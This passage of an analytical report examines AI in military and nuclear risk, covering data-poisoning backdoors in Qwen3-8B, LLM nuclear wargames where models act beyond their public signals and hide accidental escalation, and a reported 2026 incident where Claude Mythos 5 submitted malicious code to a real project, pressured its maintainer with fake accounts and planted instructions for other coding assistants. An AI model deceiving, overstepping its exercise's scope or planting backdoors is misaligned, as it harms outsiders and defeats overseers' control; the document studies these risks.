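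The clean pictures made the poisoning more effective by removing an ambiguity. In the poisoned pictures, the false label "7" always came with both a low digit and a patch, so the classifier could associate it with either. The clean pictures paired low digits with their correct labels, so the classifier learned to associate the false label with the patch. It had learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

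Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They instructed one copy to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned the other names they tried.

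A military that tested a suspect batch of data separately might therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor when it mixed the batch with its own trusted data. The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. It is strongest when the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones, as a military's trusted data for the same task often would, since the enemy would be trying to make its examples look normal.

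### Three camps at RAND

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops of 15 to 19 people each on how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn divide the opinions they heard into three camps. The "Complacents" thought that the tasks most likely to upset the nuclear balance, such as telling real missile launchers from decoys, would remain too hard for AI. The "Alarmists" thought that AI might do these tasks well enough to frighten a rival, or fail disastrously when someone relied on it. Some of them wanted to keep AI out of nuclear decisions entirely. The "Subversionists" focused on an enemy's ability to trick AI, and saw that such trickery could make nuclear war either more or less likely.

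Their stabilising case concerns mobile missile launchers. Russia and China rely on these because they are hard to find, so enough should survive a first strike to retaliate. AI that tracked them could make their survival less certain. Tracking alone would not be enough, because a launcher can drive away while a missile is in flight. In RAND's model, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, each with a ten-minute flight, to cover one launcher. An attacker firing nuclear cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two. A government that feared such a strike might fire first to avoid losing its missiles. If it believed it could fool the tracking AI, it would have less reason to fire first. Russia's tyres are a modest example, since they covered aircraft from its nuclear forces, though the weapons it feared were conventional.

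That confidence would be hard to justify, because a government cannot test its disguise on a rival's secret system, and a disguise that fools one model may not fool another. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, one patch had a net success rate of 15.2% against the model they had designed it for, but only 3.2% against a closely related one. Still, Geist and Lohn argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe about it as on what it can do. A government might therefore stay calm because it believes in a disguise that would not work.

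The destabilising case relies on the same kind of belief. A government might think it had found a pattern of missile launches and trajectories that a rival's warning AI would classify as safe, and so consider a first strike it would otherwise have ruled out. If it were wrong, it would face retaliation, so a sensible government would want far better evidence than anyone is likely to have. The danger is that a government might overestimate how well the deception would work, perhaps in a crisis where waiting also looks dangerous.

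### Who would fake an attack

Geist and Lohn's example is a real attack that does not look like one. A fake attack that looked real could be just as dangerous, because it could provoke retaliation against a country that had not attacked. But that country would have the least reason to fake the attack, because it would suffer the retaliation.

A third party might gain more. Geist and Lohn count nine nuclear-armed states with several overlapping rivalries, whereas the Cold War had essentially two sides. One of these states might hope to benefit from a war between two others, though it would risk the war spreading. A terrorist group might want such a war for its own sake but would struggle to deceive several independent sensors at once. The states most capable of that deception usually have the most to lose. An official who wanted a pretext for war could have the motive and the access, and would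 only need to deceive their own government.

A state could also fake an attack without wanting a war. It might want to see which of its rival's radars switch on and where the bombers go, or to make the rival stop trusting its alarms. In the previous section's example with a single detector, about 1 alarm in 100 was real. If an enemy added one false alarm a month, only about 1 in 34,000 would be real, and operators might dismiss the real one. The rival would probably investigate long before that happened. But if an early fake came at a tense moment, it could provoke a response that the state faking the attack never wanted. This seems a more plausible route to catastrophe than a plot to start a nuclear war, because more governments would have a reason to try it.

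Militaries are already preparing to deceive each other's AI in conventional war. Singer, in AI Frontiers, describes recent Chinese wargames about how to "break intelligence", in which AI systems on each side try to distort what the other side perceives. Deception aimed only at conventional forces could still affect nuclear ones, because ordinary military networks can feed into nuclear command systems. False data meant for an air defence commander could reach people watching for a nuclear attack.

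### When the enemy plants a goal

In all these cases, the enemy has the goal and the AI system only makes the mistake that the enemy wants. The same is true of a backdoor that makes a classifier label tanks as lorries when it sees a painted symbol. But a backdoor's trigger could also make an AI agent work towards its operators' defeat and look for another way whenever they block it. Deception would then have caused misalignment, because the agent would have a goal that its developers and operators did not intend, even though the enemy did.

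Clarke and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that poisoned training data can produce some misalignment. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming its tests, each with an instruction that its only goal was to pass. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, about the same as before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, but the rate under a normal instruction did not change. The experiments measured answers rather than actions and did not test whether the model would keep pursuing a goal when someone got in its way, so they do not show that poisoned data can give a military agent a lasting hostile goal.

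If an enemy did manage to plant a goal in a military AI, acceptance trials might not reveal it, because the enemy could choose a trigger that would appear only in wartime. A planted goal would also be harder to end than a spoofed signal, which stops when the enemy stops sending it. The goal could outlast a ceasefire or the government that ordered it, and the enemy might be unable to disable it. Once the trigger had appeared, the operators would face much the same problem as if the goal had arisen by accident in training.

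This gives the shortest-route claim some support that does not depend on how often training goes wrong by itself. Someone who doubts that developers will produce hostile systems by accident could still expect an enemy to try to produce them on purpose. The main objection is that a saboteur would usually prefer a simpler defect. A drone that ignores vehicles with a certain marking is predictable and useful to the saboteur, while an agent with a broad hostile goal could also turn on the saboteur's own country. But a saboteur may not be able to keep the defect narrow. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the poisoned examples showed only an assistant cheating on low-stakes tasks, yet the model became more likely to give misaligned answers on other topics.

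## Escalation when every system works as designed

Two frightened rivals can escalate into a war that neither wanted, even when each side's systems accurately report what the other is doing and each government responds reasonably. Investigators would then have nothing to repair, whereas they could find and fix a faulty classifier, a spoofed radar or a planted goal.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the basic problem the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour becomes less safe and arms too, which leaves the first state less safe than before. This can happen even if neither state misreads the facts, because they cannot see each other's intentions and most weapons that can repel an attack can also help to launch one.

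P. W. Singer expects AI to make this dilemma worse than earlier arms races did. In AI Frontiers he points out that Germany launched 17 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, and still had a fleet that Britain had to take seriously. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. With AI, leaders seem to think that whoever falls behind loses everything, perhaps permanently. It is also harder to tell who is behind, because a government can count a rival's ships but can't measure how well its software would perform in combat. In the 1950s Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, but Singer says both fears contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nobody has shown that a lead in military AI would be decisive, but leaders' belief that it would be is enough to create the dilemma.

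The danger is greatest when striking first brings an advantage. Suppose a government expects a loss of *S* if it strikes first, a larger loss of *D* if its rival does, and no loss if neither strikes. If *p* is the chance that the rival is about to strike, the expected loss from waiting is *pD*, so striking looks better when *p* is greater than *S*/*D*. If *S* is 60 and *D* is 100, the government would have to be more than 60% sure. If better surveillance lets it destroy most of the rival's missiles on the ground, *S* might fall to 20, and the threshold would fall to 20%. The rival can make the same calculation and see that the government now needs less evidence to strike, so it raises its own estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Most leaders would probably want far more certainty than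 the formula requires, but it shows why surveillance that works perfectly can make both sides quicker to fire.

### Losing the ability to retaliate

Any good surveillance system, such as an AI that could track mobile missile launchers, can make a rival fear a first strike, even if its owner built it only to keep watch. Edward Geist of RAND says in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists extends the worry to submarines. A threat to them would be especially serious because they are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find, and a state that doubted they could stay hidden would have little else in reserve.

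Such a state could build more missiles, plan to launch on warning, or let junior commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. All three are reasonable ways to protect a deterrent, but they also make it easier for an unwanted war to start.

The state could also automate its retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks revives Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that would retaliate by itself. The more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing whether the owner would retaliate. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A box that worked as designed could therefore deter some attacks, but it would also retaliate in situations its builders had not thought of, such as a conventional strike that met its criteria for a nuclear one.

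AI that works well could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if it isn't used in nuclear forces. Oliver Guest's report for Rethink Priorities includes a scenario in which autonomous weapons shift the conventional military balance, and the countries left much weaker become more tempted to use nuclear weapons.

### Less time, and the leader's own blind spots

Singer expects hypersonic weapons to leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. AI-assisted navigation helps these weapons steer around sensors and defences, so they get much closer before anyone detects them, though they are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles. People with so little time tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. American officials had nearly two weeks during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Singer notes that they proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later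 dropped them. A president with eight minutes would have to choose from the first ideas proposed.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, focus more on the leader's mind. They argue that current AI systems could help trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information. In an earlier chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) distinguish fast thinking, which is intuitive and handles everyday situations well, from slow thinking, which uses logic and imagination to weigh consequences that are not in front of us. A decision about nuclear war requires slow thinking. Slovic has also studied psychic numbing, the tendency of concern for victims to grow much more slowly than their number.

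Accurate software might make this worse. Suppose a system gives a president five strike options, each with a correct estimate of deaths. If the president barely feels the difference between two million deaths and four million, he or she may choose by some other feature, such as which option looks most decisive. If other systems send 200 accurate reports in the same ten minutes, the president can read only a few, and will probably notice the ones that fit what he or she already believes. These biases are especially important because the president alone decides whether to launch.

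This argument is hypothetical, and a reasonable reply is that the same software could support slow thinking. It could reduce 200 reports to the three that conflict with one another, or prompt a leader to consider what evidence would show that the attack was not real. But the leader has to want this help and have time to use it, and the other pressures in a crisis all reduce that time.

### Flash wars

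Automated forces could also escalate against each other. *The Economist* warned in December 2026 that a clash between two militaries with AI might worsen too quickly for humans to stop it (published in Spanish by Infobae as *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA*, 2026). Paul Scharre and others call this a "flash war".

A simple model shows how escalation could happen without a fault. Suppose each side's system is designed to answer any attack with one that is 10% stronger. After 20 replies, the attacks are 6.7 times as strong as the first, and after 50, 117 times as strong. Diplomats have weeks to intervene if officers approve one reply a day, but less than a minute if machines reply every second.

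More generally, if one side answers each attack with one *a* times as strong, and the other with one *b* times as strong, the conflict grows whenever *ab* is greater than 1. Developers can test only their own system. If they set *a* at 1.1 and assume a cautious rival's *b* is 0.8, the product is 0.88 and every simulated clash dies out. But the rival's developers may also have chosen 1.1 after making the same assumption, in which case the product is 1.21 and the conflict grows when the two systems meet. Singer argues that rivals will keep their best systems secret, so those systems will probably meet for the first time in a real confrontation.

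Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's software set the price of a biology textbook at about 1.27 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's software set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they pushed the price past $23 million before anyone corrected it.

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the US regulators' joint report, an investment company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest point that day, and most of that drop happened within minutes. Prices began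 to recover after an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Most of the programs had worked as their owners intended, although prosecutors later accused a British trader of contributing to the fall with fake orders.

The comparison with markets is useful but too optimistic in one respect. An exchange can pause all trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can pause two armies or undo the sinking of a ship. Markets also give programmers daily data on how their systems interact.

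The comparison with automated trading is too pessimistic in other respects. A trading program can repeat itself thousands of times using almost no resources, but drones have to fly to their targets and ships run out of missiles. These limits would slow a physical clash even if the software kept going. Cyberattacks and jamming have fewer such limits. Governments also have a strong interest in avoiding runaway escalation, and could require a person's approval for any reply stronger than the attack. They might be reluctant to do so because, according to Infobae, armies that do not use AI will lose to those that do.

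Most importantly, people still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The first hour of a flash war would therefore be more likely to sink ships and kill their crews than to destroy cities. Leaders would then face the security dilemma with very little time, against a rival that seemed to have attacked without warning. If the flash war became a catastrophe, it would probably be because of what those leaders decided next.

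### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers use simulations to study how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis because they can't observe it in a real one. According to Stanford HAI, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in 2024 with eight "nation agents" at a time, using five language models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier. Several models tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 human experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

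Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known simulation, to which Singer was partly responding. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the early Cold War. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, while State Beta had a far larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline within the story, of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine had none.

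On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, publicly signaled what it would do, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne gave each option a hidden number, from −95 to 1,000, to measure escalation.

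Payne measured deception by comparing each model's signals with its actions. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had signaled in 60% to 70% of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and consistent, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. It won six of eight games under a deadline.

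Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. The table shows the number of appearances in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 (100%) | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (100%) | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
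| GPT-5.2 | 13 (93%) | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options below zero, which were concessions ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

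The security dilemma creates pressure to escalate, but players can resist it. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In another scenario, where each side had reports that the other was about to attack, Claude opened against Gemini by pulling its forces back because it judged the intelligence too uncertain to act on. Gemini de-escalated in response.

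### What the 95% refers to

News reports reduced this study to the claim that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Payne uses the 95% figure both for the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling and for the share that saw "tactical nuclear use". King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne.

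Both figures equal 20 of the 21 games, and both fit the rest of the results. Only one of the table's 42 appearances fell short of nuclear signalling, so both sides signalled in 20 games. The game without tactical nuclear use must be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself in the alliance scenario, since neither side escalated that far.

The label "tactical nuclear use" is slightly misleading because it covers every action numbered 450 or higher, and two of the six options in that range are only threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The number of games with a nuclear explosion could therefore be a little lower than 20, and HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* slightly overstates the result when it reports that at least one nuclear weapon was fired in 20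 matches.

The 95% is also a share of games, not decisions. Games averaged about 31 decisions, and a game counted if even one of them reached the level of tactical nuclear use. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model chose options at this level in at most 11% of its actions. Nearly every game reached this level at some point, but very few went on to all-out nuclear war.

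### The accident rule

Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that Payne added to imitate miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Whenever a player's action was at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more escalatory, depending on how high the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. The player learned that the change was an accident, but the opponent saw only the resulting action.

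In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing near the end of a crisis that threatened its government's survival. It chose several tactical strikes, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". The program escalated this by three steps, to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. In another game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident escalated it by the one remaining step. In the one deliberate case, Gemini chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn. According to the scenario's instructions, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

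Payne explains this in the main text but writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war, which neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude ever did. One passage also contrasts Claude's restraint with GPT-5.2's willingness to go that far.

The LessWrong post objects that accidents in the games could only escalate. Real accidents can also reduce escalation, since an order may fail to arrive or a missile may fail to launch. Only nine steps separate nuclear signalling from full nuclear war in Payne's list, so a three-step accident covers a third of the distance. Accidents were also common, occurring 46 times across 18 of the 21 games. The post also objects that the published totals count accidental escalations together with deliberate ones.

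This criticism is largely right, and luck may have influenced the comparison between models more than the table suggests. Payne records ten instances of Claude reaching the strategic threat level, two steps below full war. If each had carried a 10% chance of an accident, with jumps of one, two and three steps equally likely, the chance of at least one unintended nuclear war would have been about 50%, so Claude could easily have had a one instead of a zero in the last column. The accidents probably also affected some deliberate choices, because opponents responded to actions that nobody had chosen.

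Still, accidents that escalate are the ones that could start a war, so the rule makes sense for studying how players handle them. The models handled them badly. Although the simulation prompted them to consider disclosing their accidents, none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and drew conclusions about the other side's character. If real governments relied on advice like this, a small malfunction could grow into a large conflict even though every later decision followed from the available evidence. The two accidental wars are therefore mixed cases, in which escalation led toward war and a pure malfunction then started it.

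### Misalignment, poor judgement or obedience

The rules of the game suggest a simpler explanation than misalignment for the escalation to nuclear war. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Players lost forces in the fighting, but deaths did not count towards victory, so a concession lost territory and earned no credit for saving lives. Human leaders have conceded in real crises, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both did over missiles in 1962, partly because they wanted to avoid deaths.

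The simulation's instructions also encouraged escalation. A commenter in nick238's forum thread *Shall we play a game?* quotes a line from the simulation's code telling the models that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools" when vital interests were at stake. A model that used nuclear weapons under these conditions was mostly playing the role its operator had given it. An operator could ask for the same thing outside a simulation. Infobae raises the possibility of bad leaders who configure their AI to put military advantage above everything else. Such a system might help cause a catastrophe while pursuing the goal its operators gave it.

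By this standard, the oddest player was GPT-5.2 in the open-ended games. It identified its position as losing but still put avoiding escalation ahead of winning. Payne suspects that its training to be helpful and harmless had given it a different objective from the one the game rewarded, though he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. If so, the behaviour that came closest to pursuing an unintended goal was restraint, which someone who wanted the model to win would not have intended but its developers would presumably have welcomed.

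Poor judgement also played a part, through the kind of prediction errors that people make too. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs just before they came true, and Claude, close to victory in one game, mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost.

Two other experiments could separate these explanations. If Payne's rules took territory away from the side that escalated further, an obedient model should become more restrained. A model with poor judgement should make better decisions when it receives accurate information about its rival's plans. A model that pursued dominance for its own sake would keep looking for ways to achieve it under either change. Payne ran neither test, so the games provide little evidence of misalignment but cannot rule it out.

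### From games to advice

Payne (2026) does not think anyone is about to give a language model control of nuclear weapons. In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account of the study, Payne argues that the results matter because models are starting to support human strategists and will soon inform combat decisions at lower levels of conflict. There is some demand for such support. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford, is quoted in Futurism as saying that senior American commanders have asked for someone who could bring them war game results during a crisis.

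The games are a poor guide to how often a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. People can question or ignore an adviser's answer, while Payne's models acted directly and had to choose something every turn. The study also had no human players, so its results can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. The blogger skyresearch correctly makes this criticism in a partisan article, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but in a different game and with older models. Payne's models are now out of date too.

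The games are better evidence of how much a model's behaviour can depend on the way a problem is presented. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a military that had tested GPT-5.2 only in slow crises would have thought it almost passive, and might then have relied on it in a fast crisis, when leaders have the least time to question its advice.

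Even an AI adviser with excellent judgement would not remove the security dilemma. If each government's AI system correctly predicts that the other government is about to mobilise, both systems may correctly advise their own leaders to mobilise first.

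## Whether today's AI failures look like wrong goals or like noise

The AI models that governments can buy for their militaries today make mistakes. If a model's mistakes keep leading to the same unintended result, the model may have a wrong goal. If it gives a different wrong answer each time it is asked the same question, it is closer to an erratic instrument. Researchers have found both patterns, though in different kinds of task.

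### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard tool from statistics to tell the two apart. They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error incoherence:

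Incoherence = Variance / Error

It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose there are 10 enemy vehicles in a valley, and three systems each count them four times.

| System | Counts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
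| C | 11, 11, 15, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

A commander could get the right number by averaging B's counts but not A's, even though A and B are equally inaccurate. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from one model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it cannot undo its first attempt. This applies, for example, to an agent that launches a missile.

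The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI risk, including how they would respond to being disconnected. Multiple-choice answers cannot be averaged like ordinary numbers, so the researchers used a version of the bias-variance formula that works on probabilities. Bias is the gap between the correct answer and the model's average probabilities for the options, and variance is the typical gap between a single run's probabilities and that average. For software, they recorded which of a project's tests the repaired code passed. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

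Their firmest finding is that, on every task, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. When asked about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run. Because models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Answers varied more in the longer half of the runs, even though accuracy was about the same. A larger reasoning budget made most models slightly more consistent, but this effect was much smaller than that of reasoning length.

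The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose noisily with size. Among the small imitation models, the larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, the AI failures a military faces would mostly be pure malfunctions.

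### What the measure leaves out

Critics object that behaving consistently across runs is different from pursuing a goal within a run. A broken radar that always shows a missile would score 0 for incoherence, the value Hägele and colleagues compare to classic misalignment. A submarine captain who picks patrol routes at random to stay hidden would score as incoherent, despite pursuing one goal very well.

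The problem is easiest to see when a task is simply passed or failed. If a model passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence (variance divided by error) is *p*. A model that fails half the time scores 0.5, and one that fails once in 100 runs scores 0.99, whether that failure was a random slip or a skilful attempt to deceive the operators.

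The finding on length also has simpler explanations. Longer tasks offer more chances for random errors, so the share of error due to noise will grow unless misaligned behaviour becomes more common just as quickly. Comparing runs on the same question partly controls for this. But a short argument may support only one wrong answer to a question while a long argument can support three, in which case longer reasoning would scatter any model's errors. On model size, Hägele and colleagues themselves call the relationship between intelligence and noise inconsistent.

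A larger gap is that the experiments gave the models little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, the second part would eventually account for most of the error, because the first part and the variance both shrink as models improve. A targeting system rewarded for recorded kills would have a badly specified objective of this kind.

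The study is therefore decent evidence that models from mid-2025 were unreliable on long, hard tasks, but only weak evidence about what a stronger model would do with a bad objective.

### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

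In the worst of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The model turned to the project only after its first attempts on the network had failed, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

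This does not look like noise, because all the steps served one outcome and the model found another means when the first was blocked, as a goal-directed system would. The behavior was also repeatable. Kumari reports that the model began the attack in 83% of runs when Anthropic restarted it from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) weakens one possible excuse for the attack, that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. In August, AISI could not say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues have since replayed the incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, the model still attacked in every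 run they observed, though when asked separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model's errors about the maintainer also favored one conclusion. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to go ahead. For example, the model found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human programmer who uses such assistants would keep the same file. Random errors would have supported the opposite view as well. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The investigators call this pattern "motivated reasoning"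 and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

This counts as misalignment if the goal is described in full. The model was trying to retrieve the data, as AISI wanted, but AISI wanted this done within the exercise. Neither AISI nor Anthropic intended the model to pursue the data at a stranger's expense. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone was misaligned in much the same way, since it destroyed the right missiles but disregarded its orders. Nothing in the published findings suggests that Mythos 5 had any goal beyond completing the exercise.

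Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises that offered a similar opportunity.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
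| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it had no workable attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

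These rates also show that incoherence is a poor guide to purpose. In an attack, steps such as investigating the outsider and preparing the code serve a single end, however rarely the model attacks. But if each model's attack rate were the same in every exercise, incoherence would be 0.4 for Mythos 5's attacks and 0.92 for Opus 4.8's, so the Opus 4.8 attacks would count as nearly all noise.

The newer Claude models may attack less because Anthropic trained them better, or because they are better at spotting a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on a real network.

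### Models in simulated crises

In *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations to look for more extreme behaviour. They found that language models could take catastrophic actions and deceive autonomously, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Stronger reasoning often increased the risk. This is hard to explain as pure noise, because a useful lie has to fit the facts it conceals, and better reasoning should reduce mere slips. But the simulations do not establish how often models would behave this way once deployed.

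Models' answers look much noisier when researchers ask them for advice in a simulated crisis. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they studied gave inconsistent recommendations, which differences in wording could not explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most.

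Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight frontier models on expert-written questions about nuclear policy, and their answers often changed from one run to the next. The most escalatory models were among the least consistent, so a military that ran a test only once could easily mistake one of them for a cautious adviser. Unlike the players in Payne's games, the models nearly always avoided nuclear use, but they chose nuclear threats far more often than use.

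Some of the variation followed a pattern, in that the models' choices depended more on which state they were acting for than on sentences urging a nuclear strike. A staff officer who had tested a model only as an adviser to his own government would therefore know little about how it would answer when playing the enemy.

A military could get nearly the same answer every time, though not a better one, by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. Shrivastava and colleagues left each model's temperature at the supplier's default. At a low temperature, any remaining error would be bias, and every headquarters that asked the same question would get the same wrong answer.

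### What a military would inherit

Little of this research applies to the narrow classifiers that make up much of military AI. Once trained, an image classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so its variance under Hägele and colleagues' method is zero and all its error is bias. The network that learned the weather instead of the tanks and the Thule radar that reported the moon would both get the score that the researchers associate with misalignment. An engineer could instead study how a classifier's errors vary between images, which would help to find the conditions it handles badly but would not provide evidence about goals.

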